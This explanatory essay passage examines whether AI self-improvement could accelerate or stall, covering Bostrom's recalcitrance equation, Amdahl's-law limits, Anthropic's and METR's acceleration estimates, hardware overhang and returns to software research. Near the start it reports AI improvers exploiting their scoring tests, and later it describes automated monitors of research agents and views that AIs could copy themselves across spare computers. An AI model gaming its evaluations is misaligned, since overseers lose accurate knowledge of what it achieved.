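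Present AI systems fairly often design new parts, which Yudkowsky distinguished from optimizing existing ones, as long as an automatic test can rank the results and the literature contains something to build on. They do much worse when they have to judge for themselves whether an idea is good enough or a line of work is finished. Yudkowsky's forecast that a program could only optimize therefore looks too strict, but his reasoning has held up better, since it is still difficult to know what a new part should do and whether it works. After the experiment with weak supervisors, Anthropic's researchers concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research was moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations that agents can work towards without exploiting them.

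Some AI systems have already exploited the tests used to score them. A flaw in one of Zelikman's scoring programs let an improver reach an "accuracy" of more than 1,000 percent. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of those the agent had resubmitted the same model, which could score higher by chance. A system that designed both its new modules and the tests for them would have many more opportunities to cheat. *ParetoRSI-Gym* mentions a recent system by Iacob and colleagues in which the agent and its evaluator develop together, so the evaluator can at least improve too.

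A fairer test of the 1998 claim would let an agent rewrite its training code, train a successor and hand the work over to it. Researchers could give each generation the same number of attempts at a new task, as the hyperagents team did with its improvers, and see whether the gains grow or shrink from one generation to the next. Shrinking gains would be good evidence of a stall, especially if extra computing power did not reverse the trend.

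## How much help from people does AI development still need?

An AI company comes close to running that test whenever it uses one model to help build the next, but its staff still do part of the work. How much they do matters to Yudkowsky's argument, because a system that improves only while people supply ideas, checks and data could stall without them.

### Effort, resistance and crossover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a simple equation for this in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

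rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort spent making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Doubling the effort against the same resistance doubles the progress. Bostrom thought resistance varied a great deal. It is high for organizations, since people put enormous effort into improving them and the world becomes only a couple of percent more productive each year. It could be low for AI hardware, because a project can buy more machines.

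In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) wrote the effort that goes into improving an AI system as αI + β, where I is the system's intelligence, αI is the effort it puts into improving itself, and β is the effort of outsiders such as a team of researchers. In this notation, αI overtakes β at what Bostrom called the crossover, the point beyond which the system's own work drives most of its improvement.

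A system can reach crossover without taking off. In the earlier example of a laboratory whose staff contribute improvements worth D every month, progress settles at D/(1 − k) a month. The system's share of that progress is k, so it reaches crossover when k passes 0.5, halfway to the Transcend Point. At k = 0.9 it would produce nine-tenths of its own improvement, but its gains would still shrink toward zero if people stopped contributing.

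Benthall shared Hanson's concern that a system makes the easiest discoveries first, so its recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement, might rise as it improves, though he didn't consider this a decisive argument against an explosion. Suppose that people supply 10 units of effort a month, and the system, which starts at level 1, supplies as many units as its level. If recalcitrance stays at 11, the system begins by gaining one level a month, reaches crossover in the seventh month, and is at level 280 after three years. If recalcitrance starts at 11 but rises by one with every level, it always matches effort, and the system gains one level a month forever. It passes crossover after nine months and is only at level 37 after three years. Bostrom, by contrast, expected recalcitrance to fall. He also thought that growing effort alone could make takeoff fairly quick, but that holds only if recalcitrance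 doesn't rise along with effort.

Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, a post and discussion for an online reading group on the book, found Bostrom's case too qualitative. She agreed that an AI near human level would attract money and interest, and so more effort. But she argued that effort rises on many projects without any of them coming to rival the rest of the world as a source of their own improvements. Bostrom gave no figure for how much the effort would grow or where crossover would come, so his argument didn't distinguish AI from other technologies. Grace said his conclusion might still be right.

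Her example was Google. If its employees spend 0.5 percent of their working time searching, making searches 10 percent faster saves 0.05 percent of their time, so the company's next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. A company can therefore depend on its own product every day and still be far from crossover. To reach it, Google would need products that helped with nearly everything its employees did. A language model that writes most of its maker's code is much closer to that than a search engine is.

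Grace also checked whether extra effort speeds up research. Government funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980, but she saw surprisingly little sign of this in the measures of progress she looked at, some of which followed almost straight lines. One technology is not much evidence, but it's a reason not to assume that doubling effort always doubles progress.

### The slowest part of research

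People can limit the pace even when they do very little of the work, because Amdahl's law applies to them as it did to the tester. A team might need ten weeks to develop a training method, spending eight weeks writing code, running experiments and analysing the results, and two weeks choosing the problem and deciding whether the method is good enough to use. If AI does those eight weeks of work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the project takes two weeks, which is five times faster.

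AI-written work may also need more checking than the team's own work did. The last column below adds a week for that.

| Share of the work AI does instantly | Weeks left for people | Speed-up | Speed-up with an extra week of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 5 | 2 times | 1.7 times |
| 80 percent | 2 | 5 times | 3.3 times |
| 90 percent | 1 | 10 times | 5 times |
| 95 percent | 0.5 | 20 times | 6.7 times |
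| 99 percent | 0.1 | 100 times | 9.1 times |

Without the extra checking, most of the benefit comes from automating the last few percent of the work. If people have to do that checking, the team could become at most ten times as fast, even if an AI did everything else.

Anthropic has already run into this limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint as Claude produced more code, and that the company called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law. The Decoder describes a future that Anthropic considers possible, in which people still set the direction of research and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. For that to happen, the tasks left to people could take no more than 1 percent of the original working time, or 0.1 percent at the higher figure, which would leave little time for reading code.

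Companies can also have AI do the checking. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that an automatic monitor examined more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automatic review, and people saw about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. But these monitors look for dangerous behaviour, and an agent can behave safely while doing bad research. To replace people in the scientific checks, an AI would have to judge results reliably, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did not.

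### Choosing problems and judging results

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thought that people who forecast an intelligence explosion misunderstood what holds research back. In his 2025 Interconnects essay *State of play of AI progress*, he wrote that machine-learning research depends on looking through data, building intuitions, and sometimes starting a large training run because of a lingering feeling. AI systems were getting better at rapid trial and error against a narrow score, which he thought would make models a bit better but would not lead anyone to attempt something like GPT-3 for the first time. A small set of artificial instructions had unexpectedly improved his own team's model at mathematics. He called this a lucky find, because no score would have led the team to it.

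A reader who expected a rapid explosion replied that *AI 2027*, the forecast Lambert was criticizing, already assumed that automating engineering would make research only about five times faster. The reader thought three times was more likely. The forecast's much larger speed-ups came from later AIs that matched the best human researchers at the whole job, including intuition. *AI 2027* estimated that people working without AI's help would need about five years to get from AI that could automate engineering to AI that could do the whole job. Lambert and his critic agreed that automating coding alone would not be enough, but disagreed about how long AI would take to learn the rest.

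AI has since improved quickly at research tasks that someone has already defined. Anthropic points to CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Success rates rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. But human researchers had already chosen the questions and decided when they had an answer.

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) propose deliberately keeping people involved in AI research. They note that earlier breakthroughs often combined a new method with a new dataset, as when the AlexNet image classifier was trained on ImageNet photographs, and that people made many wrong turns before finding these combinations. They argue that AI systems built to collaborate with researchers would find the next breakthroughs sooner and more safely than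 systems working alone. The claim about speed is reasonable as long as people contribute something AI can't. It weakens as AI catches up, because any step a company reserves for people eventually becomes the slowest one. A company might still accept the delay for safety.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have measured

In September 2026, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no person involved. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90 percent. None of the work reached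 AL5, where Claude would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution by itself.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic got these figures. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, chat messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories, some broader than others. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI rate AI's work, and that the industry has no standard method for such measurements.

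The rise from 1 to 26 percent may also make the change look larger than it is. A task reaches AL4 when a person supervises Claude instead of directing it closely, so a modest improvement in Claude could move many tasks to AL4 at about the same time. The index doesn't convert directly into research speed, either. If the tasks Claude leads had once taken 26 percent of the staff's time and now took none, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be higher, because Claude helps with most of the other tasks too, or lower, because people still supervise the tasks it leads.

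In the same month, OpenAI announced in its post *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that works under human direction and can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported that even among successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, more than half needed a person to intervene. OpenAI's next goal is to have, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can make further progress on deep learning and alignment, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

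### Is AI research actually going faster?

Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. Brinsa also reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In the system card (safety document) published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

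The most thorough outside estimate came in November, after METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing about fifteen people and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3x or 3x.

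METR based its estimate mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave a ratio of 1.4. The result also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump in otherwise steady progress.

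Lambert's essay offers another reason for caution, which is that companies treat popular benchmarks as training goals and buy data that closely resembles the questions, so scores can rise faster than general ability. Companies did this in the earlier period too, so it would explain an acceleration only if the practice had grown. Lambert's forecast that AI would not bring an obvious acceleration now looks doubtful, at least for Anthropic and for tasks with clear answers.

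METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of it. If the rate of progress has doubled from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the 2, or 40 percent. That would give Anthropic a gain ratio of about 0.4, just below crossover. This calculation is very rough, because it leaves out the help AI provided before October 2025 and assumes that human and AI effort add together. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) assumes instead that they multiply each other's value. It suggests that once a company's AIs could match its human researchers, the two together might make ten times as much progress as the people alone. If so, a doubling means that AI is still well short of replacing the staff.

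Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported a far more dramatic effect, estimating on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Even if they were right, overall progress would only double under Amdahl's law if AI sped up 55 percent of the process twelvefold and did not speed up the rest, which would include human judgement and waiting for experiments to run. But the estimates came from interviews and informal polls. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and considered a similar staff survey weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

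METR found no sign of a bottleneck serious enough to stop further progress, and some signs that AI would soon contribute more without human direction. This is the assessment's most important finding about stalling and the hardest to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying the details could help other companies go faster. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

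### Does human-made data count as help?

Even an AI that needed no supervision would have learned most of what it knows from people. Bostrom thought a human-level AI might improve very quickly by reading everything on the internet. A member of Grace's reading group asked why it wouldn't have already read most of the internet on its way to human level. Language models did this, so the gain Bostrom had in mind came early and can't be repeated.

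AI companies now buy data that the internet lacks. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that they spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. Much of that money pays for demonstrations by experts and for simulated environments in which a model can practise a task and receive a score. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds such environments, said that human expertise was a severe limit. To train models to resist attacks hidden in the text they read, he needs people who are very good at inventing such attacks, and few are available to hire.

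Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks the need for unwritten knowledge will slow self-improvement from the beginning. AI research requires designing experiments, judging which ideas are promising, and running huge computing clusters. Much of the knowledge these tasks require exists only in the heads of the people who do them, so an AI can't learn it from text. Even if every employee of a chip manufacturer wore a camera and explained their work, Reed would expect months of recording, a failed first attempt, and more months of learning how to use the material. He thinks such delays would add several years to a takeoff.

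Benthall had reached a similar conclusion from theory. A predictive system can calculate more accurately or more quickly, but only until its calculations are perfectly accurate and run as fast as its hardware allows. After that, its predictions can improve only with better data, which it has to get from the world. The argument is correct about these limits but doesn't show how far away they are. The large gains in training efficiency since 2012 suggest that they were still very distant that year.

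In its September 2026 reply to the data argument, Forethought accepts that data will become harder to improve. So far, companies have mostly raised data quality by extracting what people already know, which works only up to the level of the best human experts. Beyond that, AI has to create better examples than any that exist, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time, which uses scarce computing power.

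A second problem is that an AI might be worse at working with a design it invented than with an older one. Current models understand the transformer because people have written millions of explanations, tutorials and programs about it. If an AI invented a replacement, no such material would exist. The AI could write its own, but Forethought notes that models often learn less from such material than from human writing.

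Forethought nevertheless expects progress to accelerate, because both problems should slow every step by about the same proportion. If the steps would otherwise take 12, 6, 3 months and so on, the series would take two years. If each step takes 50 percent longer, they take 18, 9, 4.5 months and so on, and the series takes three years. Forethought would be surprised if the lack of data more than doubled the total time.

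This is correct if the handicap is constant. If it doubled with each step, every step would take 12 months and there would be no acceleration. In Bostrom's equation, Forethought multiplies recalcitrance by a fixed number, while Benthall lets it grow with intelligence. Forethought expects a fixed number because the human material would be missing equally at every stage. No step above human level can draw on better human examples, and no new design comes with a stock of explanations. AI would have to make its own substitutes each time, and Forethought thinks it can, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. That argument is convincing for mathematics and code, but less convincing for choosing a research direction, where it may take a person or an AI years to learn whether the choice was good.

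The reply also assumes an AI that already matches human researchers. Forethought agrees that missing data might significantly delay reaching that level, since companies have many examples of code but very few of good research judgement. Most of Reed's argument concerns the period before AI reaches that level, as did Yudkowsky's forecast of a stall.

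## How could computing power make the expansion after a breakthrough fast or slow?

Once an AI no longer needed people, the size of the machine it ran on could determine how quickly it grew. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky compared a clumsy seed AI with a well-made one. He thought the clumsy one would expand easily after its breakthrough, while the well-made one might have to wait years for better hardware.

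### A crude program and an efficient one

Yudkowsky thought that even a crude, barely conscious AI might need a hundred times the computing power of the human brain. Nobody knew how genes lay out the brain or how its neurons wire themselves, so a first imitation was likely to be inefficient. He pictured it taking up a tenth of the Internet twenty years later and still running "at glacial speeds". But if it broke through and became as efficient as the brain, it would need only 1 percent of its computing power for its old abilities. It could use the other 99 percent to grow, and by the time it had used all of that, it would probably have found ways to become even more efficient.

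The efficient program matches a person using a tenth of the brain's computing power and has none to spare. Yudkowsky meant that it would have only some human abilities, and that a computer's speed and exactness would make up for the missing ones.

The table compares the two programs, measuring intelligence as power multiplied by efficiency, with the brain's value set at 1 for each. For simplicity, both programs start at human level, which favors the crude one.

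| | Crude program | Efficient program |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 100 | 0.1 |
| Efficiency at the start | 0.01 | 10 |
| Intelligence at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Efficiency needed to become 100 times as intelligent | 1 | 1,000 |

Both programs need the same hundredfold gain in efficiency. The crude one only has to become as efficient as the brain, and the brain's existence proves that this is possible. The efficient one is already ten times as efficient as the brain and would have to become a thousand times as efficient, which nobody knows to be possible.Worse engineering at the start can therefore lead to a faster expansion later.

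Too little computing power can also delay the breakthrough. A program that runs very slowly takes a long time to test each idea, and it may never find the ones it needs. A superintelligence might be able to write a self-improving program for a Mac Plus, a 1980s home computer, but Yudkowsky doubted that any human or seed AI could.

The spare power also has to make the program more intelligent. Yudkowsky believed that giving a mental ability more neurons makes it faster, widens its search and sharpens its perception, though he admitted this was hard to prove. He also pointed to the chess computer Deep Thought, which had become a qualitatively better player by doing more calculation in a simple search, but chess is unusually well suited to that approach.

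### Does the first machine set the limit?

In an August 1999 email discussion with Yudkowsky, Jeff Davis objected that every system has a size limit, and that the least hardware that can support the first version is also the most that its improved descendants will have. The jump from minimal to nearly optimal efficiency might be large, he wrote, "but how can it be unbounded?"

Yudkowsky replied that a first seed AI would be massively inefficient, so once a program only slightly below human level was writing the code, the same hardware should easily be enough for an intelligence above human level. He did not know whether it would be enough for superintelligence.

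Davis was right that there is a ceiling, but nobody in 1999 could calculate how high it was. The reply assumes the same ceiling and relies on a guess about its height. If the first program is 1 percent as efficient as the best possible one, its descendants can become a hundred times as intelligent on the same machine. If it is 50 percent as efficient, they can become only twice as intelligent.

Forethought similarly argues that limits on other things, such as hardware or data, could stop an intelligence explosion long before it reaches the limits of intelligence itself, contrary to a common assumption. Even a perfectly designed silicon chip may be far less powerful than physics allows, and the available training data may leave out a great deal. Two explosions could therefore end at different levels.

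The weaker part of Davis's argument is the assumption that the AI keeps its original hardware. The owners of a promising AI would want to give it more hardware, and the amount they could add would depend on how much already existed.

### Hardware overhang

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software for them arrives. If the software comes before the hardware, the earliest powerful AI is expensive and remains rare. Yudkowsky's crude program has spare computing power in the machine it already runs on, while later writers have mostly been interested in other machines.

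Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, began with a common forecast that hardware would soon provide the brain's computing power cheaply. Software with human-level ability would follow within two decades, so human-level AI would arrive before 2060. Critics usually disputed that good software would follow from cheap hardware. Shulman and Sandberg asked what each side's view implied about the speed of takeoff.

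If the software for human-level AI is easy to write, the AI arrives about as soon as anyone can afford the hardware to run it. Sandberg (2010) explains in *Why early singularities are softer* that the first system would then use nearly all the hardware its makers could get, so the explosion could at first grow only as fast as hardware did. If the software is hard to write, hardware keeps improving for years after it is powerful enough. With computing power doubling every 18 months, a ten-year delay produces about a hundredfold surplus, as large as the crude program's reserve. Sandberg concluded that it was hard to argue coherently for a singularity that was both late and smooth.

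In 2010, he thought the evidence favoured a software bottleneck. Hardware had become a billion times more powerful since 1970, and the number of computer scientists had grown twentyfold, but AI had not improved to match. Since then, researchers have found designs that make good use of far larger machines, and they have used much of the surplus computing power while AI was still below human level. The situation is now closer to Shulman and Sandberg's early, softer case, at least if human-level AI comes from designs like today's.

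*Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) reports that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, argued that surplus computing power grows with every year that passes without the right algorithm. He expected the first AI to run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than it needed, with an Internet full of other computers to take over. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) called this surplus a "computing overhang" and thought AIs could use it to copy themselves until they outnumbered people.

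In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that in the short term, twice the money rents or buys twice the computers. As AI systems use more of the world's computers, prices rise, and manufacturers build more factories over several years. A million dollars could give an AI that started on a personal computer thousands of times more computing power, but the same proportional increase would be far more expensive for a project already using a supercomputer. Bostrom considered a fast or moderate takeoff more likely, but he could not rule out a slow one, partly because the first human-level AI might need an expensive supercomputer at a time when chips had stopped improving.

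In *Superintelligence 6*, a member of Grace's reading group doubted that there would be much of a hardware overhang, arguing that if extra hardware is cheap and can partly make up for poor software, a project should already be using a lot of it before its AI reaches human level. Another participant answered that a weaker program might not be able to use the extra hardware, but noted that the sudden jump in ability would then need explaining.

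### How many copies could the training hardware run?

Another answer to that objection is that training a present-day AI model takes much more computing power than running it. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a network with N parameters, producing one token takes about 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Training takes about 6N operations per token, because the computer must also work out how to adjust every parameter. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations, and the same hardware could generate about 3D tokens in the same time.

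Suppose a company trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days. In another 90 days, the same hardware could generate 45 trillion tokens, or about 5.8 million a second. If each copy of the model works at 10 tokens a second, roughly three times as fast as a person talks, the company can run about 580,000 copies. The size of the network cancels out, so the number of copies is the same for small and large models.

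The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The company stops training and uses all the hardware to run copies.
- The chips do as many useful operations per second when generating text as they do in training. They usually do fewer, because a model writes its tokens one after another but can process a whole training text at once. At a tenth of the training rate, there would be 58,000 copies.
- The model uses all its parameters for every token, and rereading long documents costs nothing extra.
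- Training consists only of learning from text. Companies also train models through long periods of trial and error, which changes the total.

Even 58,000 workers would be a very large research staff. A company can put every chip it can afford into training and use those chips to run the workers as soon as training ends, so no hardware has to sit idle beforehand. Davis's limit also becomes looser, because training the first version takes a much larger machine than running it does. But the company would have to choose between running copies and using the same chips to train a successor.

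Running more copies also differs from the gain Yudkowsky described, because he expected spare computing power to make one mind more intelligent. Bostrom thought extra hardware would readily provide more copies and more speed, but was less sure that it would improve the quality of an AI's thinking. Copies may share the same flaws, so if one gives up on a research problem too early, the other 579,999 may do the same.

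*Why AI may not foom*, a post on LessWrong, gives a simple way to estimate how much the extra hardware would help. Like the table above, it calculates intelligence as software quality times hardware, and it assumes that an AI with twice the hardware improves itself twice as fast. In its example, an AI in 2080 matches all the world's AI researchers combined, who have done 80 years of work by then. In its first year, the AI adds one more year of work, which improves its software by 1.25 percent. At that rate, the software takes about 55 years to double in quality.

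Eight times the hardware cuts that to about seven years, and a hundred times cuts it to less than seven months. A large overhang could make a slow process fast without any change in the program. The author also describes a financial version of the loop, in which an AI with four times the hardware becomes four times as intelligent, earns four times as much, and buys more hardware with the money.

These figures assume that an AI can divide the search for improvements perfectly among its machines. Sandberg doubted that 10,000 people could achieve in one year what 1,000 could in ten, because researchers have to see the results of one experiment before they design the next. If a hundred times the hardware made research only ten times as fast, the doubling would take five and a half years.

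### How long is the wait for more hardware?

An AI that has used up its reserve of computing power must wait for people to add machines, at least until it can build them itself. The longer of the waits Yudkowsky imagined for his efficient program was three doublings of computing power, an eightfold increase. That takes four and a half years if each doubling takes 18 months.

| Growth in computing power | Wait for 8 times as much | Wait for 100 times as much |
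|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 18 months | 4.5 years | 10 years |
| 4 times a year | 18 months | 3.3 years |
| 5 times a year | 15 months | 2.9 years |

The computing power used at the frontier of AI has recently grown by an estimated factor of roughly four to five a year. At that pace, the efficient program's long stall would last about as long as the gap between two generations of models. A stall that ended whenever the program's owners added hardware might go unnoticed, because it would look like ordinary progress.

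But this growth is much less dependable than Moore's Law was in 1998, because companies have achieved it largely by buying more chips. If a given sum bought twice the computing power every 18 months, fivefold annual growth would still require spending to roughly triple every year, which no company can sustain for long. Once budgets stopped growing, the wait would move back toward four and a half years, or past that if chips were improving more slowly by then. Today's leading projects are also in the position Bostrom worried about, since they already use some of the largest machines in existence and can't cheaply obtain a thousand times more computing power.

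### What if a better design needed only one chip?

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) forecasts a new kind of AI that needs very little hardware, and he bases this forecast on the human brain. The brain's outer layer, the cortex, consists of about a hundred million similar units, and people have used the same basic brain to invent farming, computers and rockets. The instructions for building that brain fit in a fairly small genome. Byrnes concludes that human intelligence relies on a relatively simple learning method that nobody has found yet and that language models don't have.

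Byrnes guesses that a program using this method could think at human level and speed on something like one consumer gaming chip. He thinks training it would take no more than one such chip, or about a thousandth of the computing power that developers were using for language models in 2022. If so, the world would already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies. He expects that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of research and two years of calendar time, even if the AI did nothing to improve itself.

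This is Shulman and Sandberg's late case in an extreme form. It also shows that the rule that a clumsy start leads to a faster expansion holds only while a program has to stay on the machine it started with. Byrnes's program would be extremely efficient and would have little room to expand on its own chip, but its owner could rent thousands more chips that afternoon.

One objection, similar to the one from the reading group, is that if copying, speed and larger machines improve an AI so easily, developers should use them to compensate for its weaknesses before it reaches human level, and progress should be gradual. Byrnes replies that gradual progress requires some obstacle that is slow to remove, and he can't see what it would be. But hardware could be that obstacle if his estimate of the computing power needed is wrong and the new design needs a data center. He says the estimate comes largely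 from his opinions about what the brain computes, and he doesn't defend it in the post.

The engineer Jacob Cannell also starts from the brain but reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), he argues that the brain is close to a frontier where a design can improve in one respect only by getting worse in another. Neural networks have evolved for hundreds of millions of years and reached similar solutions in several distant lineages, and human researchers have since found the same solutions. He therefore thinks a sudden software gain of many orders of magnitude is unlikely.

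He compares this with video games. Each new generation of hardware let programmers do things that had been impossible, and they learned to use it fully within a few years. No engineer is likely to get a modern game running on an old Atari, however clever the code.

Part of the dispute is about energy. Yudkowsky argued that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. Cannell estimates that the brain performs 100 trillion synaptic operations a second on ten watts. Cutting that power a millionfold would leave about one electronvolt for each operation, which he considers too little for ordinary, irreversible computing to be reliable. This is a good answer about energy, but it has little bearing on software, because a brain could use the least possible energy for each operation and still perform a thousand times more operations than the task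 requires.

Yudkowsky also thought chips had an advantage because they can perform a billion sequential steps per second, while neurons can perform about a hundred. Cannell replies that a chip working strictly in sequence leaves nearly all its circuits idle. In the time it takes to run one step of an ordinary program, the same chip can do tens or hundreds of thousands of simple calculations in parallel. Successful AI systems use chips in parallel, as the brain uses its neurons.

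Cannell estimates that training a human-level AI would take 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations, based on about 32 years of learning by a human brain. A high-end chip of 2023 could do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so one chip would need 32 years for the lower figure and about 3,200 years for the upper. Byrnes's estimate is far below this range.

Cannell then asked how quickly an AI could retrain itself if it controlled every high-end AI chip in the world. He put the total at no more than a million, enough for about 10²⁶ operations a day, and assumed that each level above human would take ten times as much training as the last. If training to human level takes 10²⁶ operations, the AI could not quite get one level higher in a week. If it takes 10²⁴, he thought the AI might get three levels higher in that time. Under his own assumptions it would be slightly slower, reaching the second level in a little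 over a day and the third after almost two weeks.

In practice, Cannell expected an AI to get much less than this. He guessed that only about a tenth of the chips would be available to rent, and that training across chips scattered around the world might waste 90 to 99 percent of their computing power. New chips take months or years to arrive. But the count of chips is from 2023, and the limit rises with the supply. If the supply had grown fourfold a year, it would be 64 times as large by 2026, and even an AI that needed 10²⁶ operations to reach human level could get two levels higher in about two days. Cannell expected this growth to change his estimates eventually, but he also thought that each year without a takeoff would make people and their AI tools harder to overtake.

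Readers raised good objections to Cannell's view of software. One pointed out that Einstein was far more productive than an average person without a much larger brain, so there might be a better way to use the same hardware. Cannell answered that ability seems to level off near the top, since 100 billion people have lived and none was ten times as capable as John von Neumann. Another reader asked why his argument would not also have ruled out the leap from animals to humans. Cannell attributes that leap to language and culture, which let people build on what earlier generations had learned, and he thinks it can happen only once.

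Cannell makes a stronger case than Byrnes about systems like today's, because his assumptions are explicit and readers can check them. His case is weaker when applied to a new design. He acknowledges that language models train on orders of magnitude more data than a person ever sees, and that with roughly the computing power a brain uses in a lifetime, they still had only part of human intelligence. So the brain must be doing something that they don't. This supports Byrnes's belief in an undiscovered method, but not his figure of one gaming chip.

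Cannell says several findings would make him take a fast takeoff more seriously, including evidence that human-level AI needs only the lower end of his range, or a breakthrough in training across distant machines. In a footnote, he says he has found possible software gains of "perhaps a few" orders of magnitude, though he thinks developers will need much of that just to reach powerful AI. One commenter on his post expected better software to improve AI by a factor of ten to a thousand over six to twelve months, until progress was held up by the need for new hardware, which is slow and expensive to get. The middle of that range, a factor of a hundred, equals the gap between Yudkowsky's crude program and the brain.

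## Can self-improvement keep accelerating if computing power stays fixed?

A hundredfold gain from better software is between six and seven doublings. Suppose AI systems did all the research behind those doublings and no chips were added. The result would be a software intelligence explosion if each doubling took less time than the one before, but progress would gradually stall if each took longer.

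### When does each doubling come sooner?

Whenever software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so the next doubling takes more work. The returns to software research, r, measure this growth in work as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

If E is all the research effort so far and S is software efficiency, S grows as E^r. For S to double, E has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. The workforce has doubled in the meantime and does the work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

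2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. At r = 1 the two effects cancel. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35 percent longer | 4.5 years |
| 0.8 | 19 percent longer | 2 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11 percent shorter | 6.3 months |
| 3 | 37 percent shorter | 2.7 months |

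An r of 1.2 would have to fall at some point, because staying there would mean infinitely many doublings in about nine months, and a fixed set of chips can't do unlimited work.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the threshold with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two such AIs. If the next doublings need 6 papers and then 18, they take 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress slows (r is about 0.6). If they need 3 papers and then 4.5, they take 1.5 months and just over one month, and the whole series of doublings ends within eight months (r is about 1.7).

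With r at two-thirds, the program follows the square-root equation from earlier in this account. It keeps improving forever, though at a falling percentage rate, so a fizzle is not a stall in the 1998 sense. Forethought calculates that even at r = 0.7, starting from one doubling a month, software would become about 30 times better in a little under a year. That may be close to the present yearly pace of AI progress, including gains from new hardware.

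### How large is r?

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of human research effort. Forethought relies most on Epoch AI's study of image recognition, which measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. The central estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for learning to play games from limited data and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

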